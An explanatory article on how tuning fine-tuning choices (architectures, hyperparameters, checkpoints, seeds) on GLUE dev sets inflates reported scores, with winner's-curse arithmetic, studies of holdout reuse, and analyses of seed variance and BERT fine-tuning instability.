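# Choosing architectures and hyperparameters during fine-tuning: how tuning on the evaluation set inflates results, and how to report them honestly

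## What is chosen during fine-tuning, and on which data

Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on labelled examples of one task. People must decide how fast the model should learn, when to stop training and what to add to the model, and they usually do so by trying several options and comparing scores.

Suppose a team wants a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They design twenty classification heads for a pretrained language model. A head is the small set of layers on top that turns the model's internal numbers into a yes or a no. They train all twenty and score each on 277 labelled sentence pairs from GLUE, a public collection of language tests. The best head gets 222 pairs right, so the team writes a paper about that head and reports 80.1% accuracy.

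The team used the 277 pairs twice, first to choose a head and then to estimate how well that head does on new sentences. Most people would not call this cheating, and the arithmetic is correct, but the 80.1% for the best of twenty heads reflects both how good that head is and how well it happens to suit those particular pairs. To judge how serious this is, a reader needs to know everything the team chose, which is usually more than the head, and which data they used for each choice.

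### Four kinds of choice

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave the recipe that most later work follows. BERT is a language model that Google researchers pretrained on books and Wikipedia. To adapt it to a classification task, they add one new layer on top and then train every weight on the task's labelled examples for a few passes, or epochs. For a two-label task, the new layer has 2,048 weights, in a model of 340 million. Devlin and colleagues report that their results can be reproduced in an hour or less on one Google Cloud TPU. This speed is a good part of the problem, because it makes trying twenty variants easy.

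The team in the example chose an **architecture**, meaning the structure of the parts they added. These parts can be something other than a head. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) insert small modules called adapters inside every layer of BERT. Each adapter compresses the layer's output to a few numbers and expands it again, while the original weights stay frozen. This is an early case of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), in which only a small set of added or selected weights is trained. The size of the compressed output and the placement of the adapters are architectural choices. When a program makes such choices, the procedure is called an architecture search. Houlsby and colleagues ran one as a baseline, for a week on thirty machines, and it tried more than 10,000 models per task on average.

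**Hyperparameters** are settings fixed before training starts. Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates for each GLUE task. They suggest two batch sizes, three learning rates and three epoch counts for other users, and they think it reasonable to try all eighteen combinations because runs are short.

Training also produces **checkpoints**, which are saved copies of the model at different points in the run. Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the best score, which may not be the last one. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) compared scoring the model once at the end of three epochs, once per epoch, and ten times per epoch. Scoring ten times per epoch yields thirty candidate checkpoints from a single training run, and its best scores were the highest of the three.

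Then there is the **random seed**, the number that fixes the initial weights of the new layer and the order of the training examples. Scores on small tasks move with the seed, sometimes by several points, so people train the same configuration several times and keep the best run. (A configuration here is one complete set of choices: architecture of the added parts, hyperparameters and stopping rule.)

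Choosing an architecture, a learning rate, an early-stopping point or a seed affects the winner's score in the same way, even though practitioners regard the architecture as their contribution, the learning rate and early stopping as routine details of training, and the seed as luck. In every case, somebody scores several trained models on the same limited set of examples and keeps the best one. Two runs that differ only in their seed are the same method, yet picking the better one still raises the number in the table. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, accordingly treat the seed as one more setting to tune.

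The choices also multiply. If the team tried each of its twenty heads at four learning rates, its search budget (the number of configurations it trained and scored) was eighty. If it also ran five seeds per configuration and evaluated after each of three epochs, it computed 1,200 scores on the same 277 pairs, though its paper will probably mention only the twenty heads.

### Training, validation and test data

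The textbook remedy is to divide the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. In the usual procedure, as Dodge and colleagues describe it, a practitioner trains some number of models, evaluates each on validation data, and then evaluates the best of them on test data.

Fine-tuning fits the model's weights to the training data. A score on these examples does not predict how well the model will do on new ones, because large models can memorise them. When Fregonara and colleagues deliberately trained models on the same examples they used for scoring, accuracy on three GLUE tasks was between 98.9% and 100%.

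Validation data influence the final model much less than training data do, because they affect only which finished model is chosen, not its weights. Test data should have no influence at all. Researchers score the chosen model on them once, and because no decision depended on these examples, the score is a fair estimate of how the model would perform on more data of the same kind.

A dataset's official name often doesn't show how a paper uses it. The *selection set* is the set of labelled examples used to choose which configuration, checkpoint or seed to keep. The *reporting set* is the one used to compute the published score. *Test-tuning* means using the reporting set as the selection set, whatever its official name. The team with the twenty heads was test-tuning, even though GLUE calls those 277 pairs a development set.

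### GLUE and its small tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing English datasets into one benchmark, *GLUE*, with a public leaderboard. They deliberately included tasks with little training data, to favour models that carry general knowledge of language from one task to another. Three of these small tasks are used constantly in work on fine-tuning. In RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In MRPC (the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus), it judges whether two sentences from news stories mean the same thing, and in CoLA (the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability), whether a sentence is grammatical. SST-2, in which a model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, is a useful comparison because it has far more training data. The sizes below are for the copy that Hugging Face hosts; Dodge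 and colleagues count one more dev example each for MRPC and SST-2.

| Task | Training examples | Dev examples | Test examples | Metric | Worth of one dev example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | accuracy | 0.36 points |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | accuracy and F1 | 0.25 points of accuracy |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation | 0.10 points of accuracy, about 0.25 of the metric |
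| SST-2 | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | accuracy | 0.11 points |

F1 combines the share of predicted paraphrases that are real with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds. Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and papers usually multiply it by 100. It is more sensitive than accuracy to a single prediction. If 69% of CoLA's dev sentences are acceptable, as the majority-class score in Houlsby and colleagues implies, one more correct sentence adds roughly a quarter of a point for a model scoring around 60.

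The last column is the most useful one for reading results tables. On the hidden RTE test set, Houlsby and colleagues got 71.5 with adapters and 70.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. That gap of 1.4 points is 42 of the 3,000 sentence pairs, but on the dev set it would be only four pairs. A task with a lot of training data can still have few dev examples for choosing a setup. SST-2 has 27 times as much training data as RTE but fewer dev examples than CoLA.

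GLUE's WNLI task, which tests pronoun resolution, is even smaller, with 71 dev examples, and most papers leave it out. Wang and colleagues point out that some of its training and dev examples share a sentence but have opposite labels, so a model that memorises the training data gets those dev examples wrong. Excluding WNLI was still standard in 2025, according to *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), which tests a training method on the other GLUE tasks.

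### How the dev set became the reporting set

GLUE does provide a proper test set for reporting results. The download includes the test sentences but not their labels, so researchers upload their model's predictions to the GLUE website, which returns the scores. Wang and colleagues used the dev and test sets correctly for their own baselines. They trained three runs of each baseline, picked the run with the best dev performance, and reported its test score.

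The GLUE site accepts two submissions a day, to keep people from tuning on the hidden labels through repeated uploads. *SuperGLUE* (2019), its harder successor, allows two a day and six a month. The limits make sense, since a team that uploaded all twenty heads and published the best score would still be tuning on the test set. But they also make the server impractical for large experiments, because submitting twenty heads would take ten days on GLUE and more than three months on SuperGLUE.

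So researchers turned to the labelled data they had locally. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, give this explanation for what they call a common practice, treating the dev set as the test set. Their own study, which by their run counts needed about 1,000 fine-tuned models, did not use the server either. They split a new validation set off from the training data and used the official dev set only for reporting. This shows that the dev set can be used for honest reporting, as long as nobody has also selected on it.

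Once enough papers had published validation scores, those became the scores that new work tried to beat. Dodge and colleagues, for example, compared their BERT results with six published validation scores from four papers, but no test scores.

### Which published scores came from where

Dev data are meant for selecting architectures and hyperparameters, so a paper that selects on them is not suspect for that reason alone. Whether its published score is inflated depends on which data the score came from.

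BERT is the clearest case of clean selection. Devlin and colleagues chose the learning rate for each task on the dev set. The larger model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they also trained it from several random restarts and kept the one with the best dev score. They then submitted to the GLUE server once for each of their two model sizes, and their main GLUE table reports the scores it returned. Any luck the chosen restart had on the dev set therefore did not inflate the reported scores.

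Fregonara and colleagues nevertheless list BERT among the works that tune on the test set, citing its passages about the search and the restarts. Those passages do describe selection, but the headline scores were computed on labels that Devlin and colleagues never had, so BERT's main results don't belong on that list. The case is less clear for its side experiments, because the tables that compare model sizes and pretraining variants report dev scores. The model-size scores are averages over five restarts, though, so they don't benefit from picking a lucky one.

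Houlsby and colleagues worked in much the same way. For each GLUE task they tried three learning rates, two training lengths (3 or 20 epochs) and three adapter sizes, eighteen combinations in all. Because training was unstable, they re-ran with five seeds and kept the model that did best on the validation set. If the five seeds covered every combination, which the paper does not specify, they scored ninety models per task. Their best-known result, an average of 80.0 for adapters against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, comes from the GLUE server, so selecting on validation scores did not inflate it. Their curves of GLUE accuracy against the number of trained weights use validation scores, and one set plots the best model at each point, so those curves deserve more caution. They also list the adapter design changes they tried and dropped, which shows some of the search behind the final design.

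*RoBERTa* (2019), a retrained and improved BERT, reports both kinds of score in one table. The upper half covers single models, for which the researchers tried six combinations of batch size and learning rate, stopped early based on the dev score, and reported the median dev score of five seeds. Taking the median removes the advantage of a lucky seed, but the settings and the checkpoint were still chosen on the same examples used for the score, so this half is test-tuned and Fregonara and colleagues are right to list it. The lower half covers ensembles of five to seven models per task, scored by the server. On RTE, the single model scores 86.6 and the ensemble 88.2. Dodge and colleagues later used the 86.6 for comparison.

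Chen and colleagues name four PEFT papers from 2021 and 2022 that used the dev score to decide when to stop training and then reported that same score. In their own test on RTE, this practice raised one method's score by about ten points. They exempt LoRA, which learns a compact update to the weight matrices, and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms, from this criticism.

### Why these tasks still matter

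These problems persist because people still use GLUE. *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on a language model small enough for devices with 2 MB of memory, uses the GLUE validation set as its test split and gives the usual reason, that only the training and validation labels are public. Fregonara and colleagues (2026) trained 21,600 of their 36,000 models on the GLUE tasks RTE, MRPC and CoLA.

The same problem arises on benchmarks other than GLUE. On a 300-question benchmark, one answer changes accuracy by a third of a percentage point, so trying many prompts, checkpoints or model variants and publishing the best result inflates the score. Larger evaluations can have this problem too. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes rather than on a few hundred fixed questions, yet *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could test several private variants there, withdraw the weaker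 ones and put only the best on the public leaderboard. The paper recommends banning such withdrawals, strictly capping the number of private variants, and disclosing how many each company tested.

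## Why the best score among many is too high

Each of the twenty heads in the earlier example got a fair score, in that its count of correct answers was about as likely to come out a little high as a little low. But when the team looks only at the top score, that score tends to be too high, because lucky heads are more likely to come first.

The amount of luck in the top score depends on the number of candidates, the number of examples, how alike the candidates are and how much their true quality differs. Averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate it.

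### From one score to the best of several

Call a model's *true quality* the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of sentence pairs of the same kind. Nobody can observe it. The team observes

measured score = true quality + noise,

where the noise comes from having these 277 pairs and not some other 277. For a model picked in advance, the noise averages zero over all the sets the team might have had. Its typical size is the standard error, which for a true accuracy p on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% this gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 277) = 0.0275, or 2.75 points, so on about two sets in three the model scores between roughly 67 and 73.

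Now give the team two models that are both truly 70% accurate. Each has an even chance of scoring above 70, and the higher of the two scores is too high unless both models had bad luck, which happens one time in four. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, extend the argument to K equally good candidates, whose best score beats the truth with probability 1 − (1/2)^K. With five candidates that is 97%. With twenty, the chance of the best score not being too high is about one in a million. (This assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which is wrong for models scored on the same pairs; the correction comes below.)

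Accuracy on a few hundred examples approximately follows a bell curve, so we can estimate the bias from the average size of the largest of N independent draws from that curve. The largest draw lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on combining noisy judgements, multiplies this number by the standard deviation of the noise to get the winner's average overestimate. For the twenty candidates, that is 1.87 × 2.75, or 5.1 points. The team would report about 75% for a method that gets 70%, even though the nineteen discarded heads are exactly as good as the one it reported.

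### Noise that the candidates share

That calculation assumes each of the twenty models was scored on its own 277 pairs, but they were all scored on the same ones. If the set has unusually many hard pairs, all twenty scores drop together, which doesn't favor any of them. Only noise that differs between models produces the bias.

*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) points out that checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base model often succeed and fail on the same prompts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this kind of similarity as one reason why researchers have overfitted popular test sets less than theory allows.

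The team can measure the similarity directly. Let d be the share of examples on which one model is right and another is wrong; in a two-label task, that is simply the share on which their answers differ. The gap between the scores of two equally good models then has a standard error of √(d/n). Half of that variance belongs to each model, so each has a private noise of √(d/(2n)). If any two of the twenty models differ on 10% of the pairs, the private noise is √(0.05/277), or 1.34 points, and the best of twenty looks 1.87 × 1.34 = 2.5 points too good. (As a check, two unrelated models at 70% would differ on 42% of the pairs, and the same formula gives back 2.75.)

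The 10% is an assumption for the example. A real team has the predictions on disk and can count.

The table gives the average overstatement, in accuracy points, when all the candidates have a true accuracy of 70%.

| Candidates | Best of N, in standard deviations | 277 examples, independent noise | 277 examples, models differ on 10% | 3,000 examples, models differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
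| 5 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few candidates. In the fourth column, going from one candidate to ten adds 2.1 points, and going from ten to a hundred adds another 1.3, so a team that tried only a handful of heads still has a biased score. Adding evaluation examples reduces the bias more reliably than trying fewer candidates. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. With 3,000 examples, the size of RTE's hidden test set, a search over a hundred candidates produces less bias than a search over five does on the dev set.

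The bias also depends on how similar the candidates are. Checkpoints from one run tend to agree on most pairs, so picking the best of the 1,200 scores in the earlier example produces less bias than picking the best of 1,200 separately designed models would.

### Optimism and regret

Real candidates are not all equally good, so a search can pick a worse one. Suppose the team has only two heads, with true accuracies of 72% and 70%, and on 10% of the pairs one is right and the other is wrong. The gap between their measured scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the worse head scores higher in about one search in seven.

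When that happens, the team loses two points of real accuracy. The true quality lost by not picking the best available configuration is the *selection regret*, which averages 0.3 points over all searches. *Optimism* is the amount by which the winner's score on the selection set exceeds its average score on fresh data, and here it averages 0.4 points. It would be 0.8 if the two heads were equally good, and about 0.02 if the gap between them were five points, because the better head would then win almost every time. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves in general that differences in true quality can only reduce this bias, and that with enough data it vanishes if a single candidate is best.

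A search over twenty heads usually falls in between. If their true accuracies are spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 1.34 points, the same as the private noise, then half of the variance in their scores (leaving the shared noise aside) reflects real quality. The formula in *Decision System Engineering* multiplies the earlier overestimate by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it from 2.5 points to 1.8. The winner scores about 3.5 points above the average head, but its true accuracy is only about 1.8 points above average. The head with the highest true accuracy is 2.5 points above average, so the winner falls about 0.7 short of it.

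The search was worth doing because it found a head 1.8 points better than a random pick would have been. The other 1.8 points of the apparent gain came from choosing the highest of many noisy scores, and the team would be wrong to report them as improvement.

If the team now scores the winner on fresh pairs that played no part in the choice, the noise in the new score averages zero. The reported figure drops by about 1.8 points, which removes the optimism. The regret remains because the team still has the slightly inferior head it picked. To reduce the regret, it needs a larger selection set or another way to make the comparison less noisy.

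### How bad it can get for any kind of noise

The bell curve is an assumption, and a cautious reader may want a limit that doesn't depend on it. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove one, with every theorem checked by computer. Add up the noise variances of all M candidates and call the sum V. Then the best score overstates the quality of the best candidate by at most c√V on average, where

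- c = √((M − 1)/(2M)) if the candidates' noise is independent;
- c = (M − 1)/M if no two candidates have negatively correlated noise, which is the usual situation when they share a set of examples.

Both constants are exact, meaning that some pattern of noise reaches them. For independent noise, the worst pattern has one candidate with no noise while the others usually score slightly low and occasionally very high, which isn't how real candidates behave. For the twenty configurations above, √V is 12.3 points, so the ceilings are 8.5 points for independent noise and 11.7 for shared examples, while the bell-curve estimates are 5.1 and 2.5. The gap between the ceilings and the estimates also widens as M grows. A team can use these constants to rule out a large bias, but not to estimate its actual bias.

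Sharing examples reduces the bias even though its constant is larger, because the constants are per unit of variance. A team with a fixed number of labelled examples can make the candidates' scores independent only by giving each candidate fewer examples, which raises the variance. Viakhirev and colleagues measured this effect. They configured one language model with seven billion weights (a "7B" model), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in eight ways, with or without randomness in its answers, worked examples in the prompt, and step-by-step reasoning. They ran all eight on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and treated the accuracy on all 4,000 as true quality. Then they drew 20,000 small samples of these questions and, for each sample, picked the configuration that scored best on it.

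When all eight configurations were scored on the same 64 questions, the best score was 3.09 points too high on average. When each configuration was scored on its own eight questions, also 64 in total, the best score was 18.87 points too high. Across nine sets of candidates, both measurements were precise enough to compare in 220 cases. Sharing questions gave less bias in all of them, typically by a factor of nearly five.

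These figures compare the winner's score with the true quality of the *best available* configuration. The optimism defined above instead compares it with the true quality of the configuration the team chose, which is what a reader of the final paper wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing among treatments in randomised experiments, finds both definitions in the literature, along with one that compares the winner with a control group. Adding the regret to these figures gives the optimism. The regret was 0.44 points with shared questions and 2.54 with separate ones, so the winners' scores overstated their true quality by 3.5 and 21.4 points.

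The experiment also gives some support to the bell-curve arithmetic. With 64 shared questions, the bell-curve approximation predicted a bias of 3.05 points, and the true bias was 3.09. The approximation fails when nearly perfect models are tested on very few examples. With eight candidates, all above 95% accuracy and each tested on only eight examples, it predicted a bias of about 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the true bias was between 2.1 and 2.4. At 277 examples and 70% accuracy, the approximation should be good.

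All the noise in this experiment comes from sampling questions, because each candidate got only one set of answers and nobody retrained anything. In fine-tuning, the random seed also affects the score. Viakhirev and colleagues included sixteen seeds of one small image classifier as a candidate set, and the true accuracies of the resulting models differed by 2.4 points from best to worst. The winning seed's lead is therefore partly real for that saved model, and a fresh reporting set would confirm that part. But somebody who trains the same configuration again with a new seed loses it.

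### Two older demonstrations

Varma and Simon generated at least a thousand datasets in which there was nothing to learn. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, and each sample had 6,000 random numbers as features, imitating the gene activity measurements that medical researchers were then using to classify tumours. The classes did not differ, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%.

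They then tuned two kinds of classifier by ordinary cross-validation, holding out part of the 40 samples, training on the rest, testing on the held-out part, and repeating until every sample had been tested. They kept the hyperparameters with the lowest cross-validation error, which averaged 37.8% for one classifier and 41.7% for the other. On 20,000 new samples, both had the expected 50% error. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the error estimate was over 20 percentage points too low, a gap that could be mistaken for a real finding in a medical paper.

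The standard error of an error rate near 50% on 40 samples is about 8 points, so the 12.2-point bias is roughly what one would expect from picking the best of ten independent candidates, and the 8.3-point bias from picking the best of four. Repeating the whole tuning procedure inside each round of cross-validation ("nested" cross-validation) removed nearly all of the bias.

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) drew a thousand datasets of 64 examples each from a source they had designed. On each dataset, they tuned a classifier step by step to lower its cross-validation error. On average, that error fell throughout. The true error, which they could calculate because they knew the source, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls this pattern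 overtuning.

Their comparison of a simple and a flexible classifier is closer to the problem of architecture search. The simple one had two hyperparameters. The flexible one had a separate hyperparameter for every input feature and included the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On thirteen benchmark datasets, it was significantly better on one and significantly worse on most. On the heart dataset, which had 170 training examples and thirteen features, the flexible classifier had a better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a much worse test error (22.8% against 16.7%). That is six points of regret, and the team doing the tuning would have seen only the better selection score. Adding options to a search can make its result worse, even when all the original options are still available.

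To measure the optimism, they compared tuning on the whole dataset once and then cross-validating with the chosen settings against tuning again in every round of cross-validation, using only that round's training data. Even with just two hyperparameters, tuning once made the error look lower on all thirteen datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points. The largest bias was on a breast cancer dataset, where the error rates of three learning algorithms, all evaluated properly, were within 0.22 points of each other.

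Cawley and Talbot found that the bias doesn't cancel when every method in a table gets the same treatment. They examined a widely used shortcut in which researchers tuned on the first five of a hundred data splits and then used the median settings for all hundred. On the heart dataset, the shortcut made one classifier look 1.01 points better and a competitor 0.27 points better. When they evaluated the first classifier with the shortcut and two competitors without it, the first came out significantly better than both, although the three were indistinguishable under a proper evaluation. The shortcut also inflated results most where tuning was least reliable, so the comparison hid that weakness.

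### When each trial depends on earlier scores

So far, the team has listed all its candidates before seeing any scores. Most searches instead use earlier scores to choose later candidates. Somebody notices that the wide heads did well and tries five more, or a search program does the same thing automatically. Statisticians call such a search adaptive.

Suppose the wide heads did well partly because these 277 pairs happen to suit them. If the list of candidates had been fixed in advance, the next candidate's luck would be a new draw, averaging zero. The five extra wide heads instead share the luck that made the team notice wide heads. The team can then look for a second lucky feature to combine with the first, then a third, and the luck accumulates.

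Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how quickly this can happen, again with data that contain nothing to learn. They had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. They selected features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set but 50% on new data. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is only half a percentage point, and the best of 10,000 unrelated random classifiers would have scored about 52%.

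*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyzes contest leaderboards. For k models fixed in advance, the largest error in their scores on n examples grows like √(log k / n). If each model may depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n). Going from 10 models to 1,000 multiplies √(log k) by 1.7 and √k by 10. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the usual guarantee no longer gives a useful bound on the error once k reaches n. On RTE, an adaptive search over eighty configurations with five seeds each trains 400 models, which is past that point.

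To prove that the worse rate can occur, they describe an attack that needs no model. The attacker submits k files of random labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. Each kept file agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. On 277 pairs, the best of a hundred random files scores about 57% or 58%, and the vote scores about 63%. With a thousand files, the best scores about 60% and the vote about 86%. All of these have an expected accuracy of 50% on new pairs.

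Both papers propose fixes that release less information. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's algorithm, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Its worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which compares a model's training score with its held-out score. It returns the training score if the two are close, and otherwise returns the held-out score with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, the procedure stops. A fine-tuning team can apply the Ladder's rule by hand. In the version Blum and Hardt tested, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two models. On RTE, that is 1.9 points for models that differ on 10% of the pairs, so a new head would have to get at least six more pairs right than the current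 best to count as an improvement.

Ordinary research mostly comes nowhere near the worst case. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality and found little overfitting to its 3,600 public labels. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that the best models on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test pictures and hundreds of published results, also did well on newly collected pictures. Its explanation is that a task with many classes is harder to overfit. Neither case is very reassuring for small GLUE tasks such as RTE, MRPC and CoLA, which have far smaller dev sets and only two labels each.

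In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small selection set, which stayed the same from round to round. The final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on 600 other items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

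The bias grew over the rounds. With 64 items, a version accepted in the first round overstated its gain by 3.2 points on average, and after 11 to 20 rounds the overstatement was 7.2 points. With 256 items, it rose from 0.1 to 1.7 points. However, the bias grew more slowly than the separate rounds would suggest. Hu and Tang think this is because, once the loop has accepted a lucky version, a new candidate needs a good deal of luck or real quality to beat its inflated score. Chen and Li rely on the same effect when they reuse an old selection set to test whether an updated model beats the one it would replace.

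Hu and Tang's candidates were pieces of text, not fine-tuned weights, so the figures may not carry over exactly. But 256 items is close to the size of RTE's dev set, and the bell-curve calculation also gives a range of 1 to 5 points for a moderate search on that set.

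## Measuring variation between random seeds on small GLUE tasks

Before the team compares twenty heads, they should train one head several times, changing only the random seed, to see how much the score varies. If the same head gets 68% on one run and 73% on the next, a three-point lead for another head is weak evidence that it is better. The standard deviation of the repeated scores is the *run-to-run standard deviation*. When a paper reports this figure, readers should check what varied between runs, because usually only the seed changed and the data split stayed the same.

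Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured variation between seeds only late in their project. They fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek, saw almost no change in accuracy, and for several weeks blamed their training data and built five more corpora. Then they trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was wider than any of the differences between single runs they had been interpreting, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

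### 2,100 runs of the same model

Dodge and colleagues did the same thing on a much larger scale with BERT-large, which has 340 million weights. They kept the standard recipe (three epochs, batches of 16 examples, a learning rate of 0.00002) and changed only the random seeds. One seed usually sets both the initial weights of the new layer and the data order, but they used a separate seed for each and combined 25 initialisations with 25 data orders. This took 625 runs each on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, plus 225 (15 by 15) on the larger SST-2, for a total of 2,100.

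The run-to-run standard deviation was 6.9 points on RTE, 6.1 on MRPC, 10.1 on CoLA and 0.28 on SST-2. Fixing either the data-order seed or the initialisation seed hardly reduced the spread. On RTE, it averaged 6.6 points when only the data order varied and 6.7 when only the initialisation did. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained from scratch, where varying either source alone produced about nine-tenths of the spread that both produced together.

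On the three small tasks, some runs diverged, meaning they did no better than always guessing the most frequent label, which scores 53% on RTE and 0 on CoLA's metric. The RTE and MRPC scores therefore formed two peaks, one for the runs that worked and one for the runs that failed, and a standard deviation describes such a distribution badly. For example, if one RTE run in six ended at 53% and the others averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard deviation across all runs would be 6.7 points.

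The best RTE run scored 77.3, while two earlier papers had reported 70.0 and 70.4 for the same model and recipe. On MRPC, the best BERT run (91.4) beat the published scores of three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Dodge and colleagues took this as a warning against comparing models by their reported scores. Chance alone could explain the RTE gain. The highest of about 500 draws from a bell curve lies roughly three standard deviations above the mean, so working runs that average 70% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points should produce a best score of about 77.6. Dodge and colleagues had no fresh data to score the best run on, so nobody knows how much of the seven-point gain would hold up on new examples.

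They also concluded that some seeds are better than others. On each task they compared the best initialisation with the worst, and the best data order with the worst, and all eight differences were statistically significant. But they picked the best and worst after seeing the scores. Even if 25 seeds were equally good, comparing the best and worst after 25 runs each would typically give a p-value (the probability of so large a gap arising by chance) of about 0.01. Five of their eight p-values are between 0.003 and 0.03, roughly what equally good seeds would give. The evidence is much stronger for initialisation on MRPC and RTE and for data order on SST-2. One initialisation also ranked first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST-2. If the rankings were random, some seed would do at least that well on each of these tasks in only about one in 2,600 experiments.

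Failing runs can usually be identified early in training. For a budget equal to 20 full MRPC runs, the best plan Dodge and colleagues found was to start 41 runs, stop 30 of them after 30% of training, and finish the other 11. Such plans gave small but fairly consistent gains.

### Why the runs failed

Earlier papers had blamed failed runs on small training sets or on "catastrophic forgetting", in which fine-tuning erases what the model learned in pretraining. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. Failed runs had forgotten some of what BERT had learned about language, but mostly in the top ten or so of its 24 layers. They had also learned nothing about RTE, since even their training loss was no better than random guessing. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the training failure caused the forgetting.

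To test the effect of dataset size, they cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI (a question-answering task) to 1,000 training examples each and trained with 25 seeds. Training for three epochs on the small sets produced many more failed runs. When they instead trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, no runs failed on MRPC or QNLI and only one failed on CoLA. Small datasets had seemed unstable because three epochs on them is very few training steps.

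In the failed runs, the gradients (the signals that determine how each weight changes) nearly disappeared in the lower layers, so most of the network stopped learning. Part of the cause was a detail of the optimiser. Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, keeps running averages that start at zero and are therefore too small at first. The original algorithm corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate at step t by

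√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t).

BERT's version left the correction out, so its updates were about 6.5 times their correct size at step 10 and 3.2 times at step 100. Three epochs on RTE with batches of 16 take only 468 steps, and at the last step the updates were still 1.6 times their correct size. On a task with hundreds of thousands of examples, the factor is close to 1 for most of training.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, independently found the same cause, and both groups recommend restoring the correction and training for longer. Without the correction, 48% of Zhang and colleagues' RTE runs scored below 55%. They list Dodge and colleagues among the many who used the uncorrected version. Zhang and colleagues also tried resetting the top layers of BERT to random values before fine-tuning, because those layers are specialised for the pretraining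 task.

The table gives standard deviations across runs, in points. Papers use different metrics for MRPC, and Zhang and colleagues chose checkpoints on one half of each dev set and scored their models on the other half.

| Study and recipe | Seeds | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues, standard | 625 runs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, standard | 25 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 25.6 |
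| Mosbach and colleagues, corrected, 20 epochs | 25 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected, 3 epochs | 20 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected, longer, top layers reset | 20 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The two CoLA figures for the standard recipe differ greatly, probably because different numbers of runs failed. One failure in forty would produce a spread like the first, and one in four a spread like the second. Fixing the optimiser removes most of this variation, but runs that fit the training data equally well still differ by a few points on the RTE dev set.

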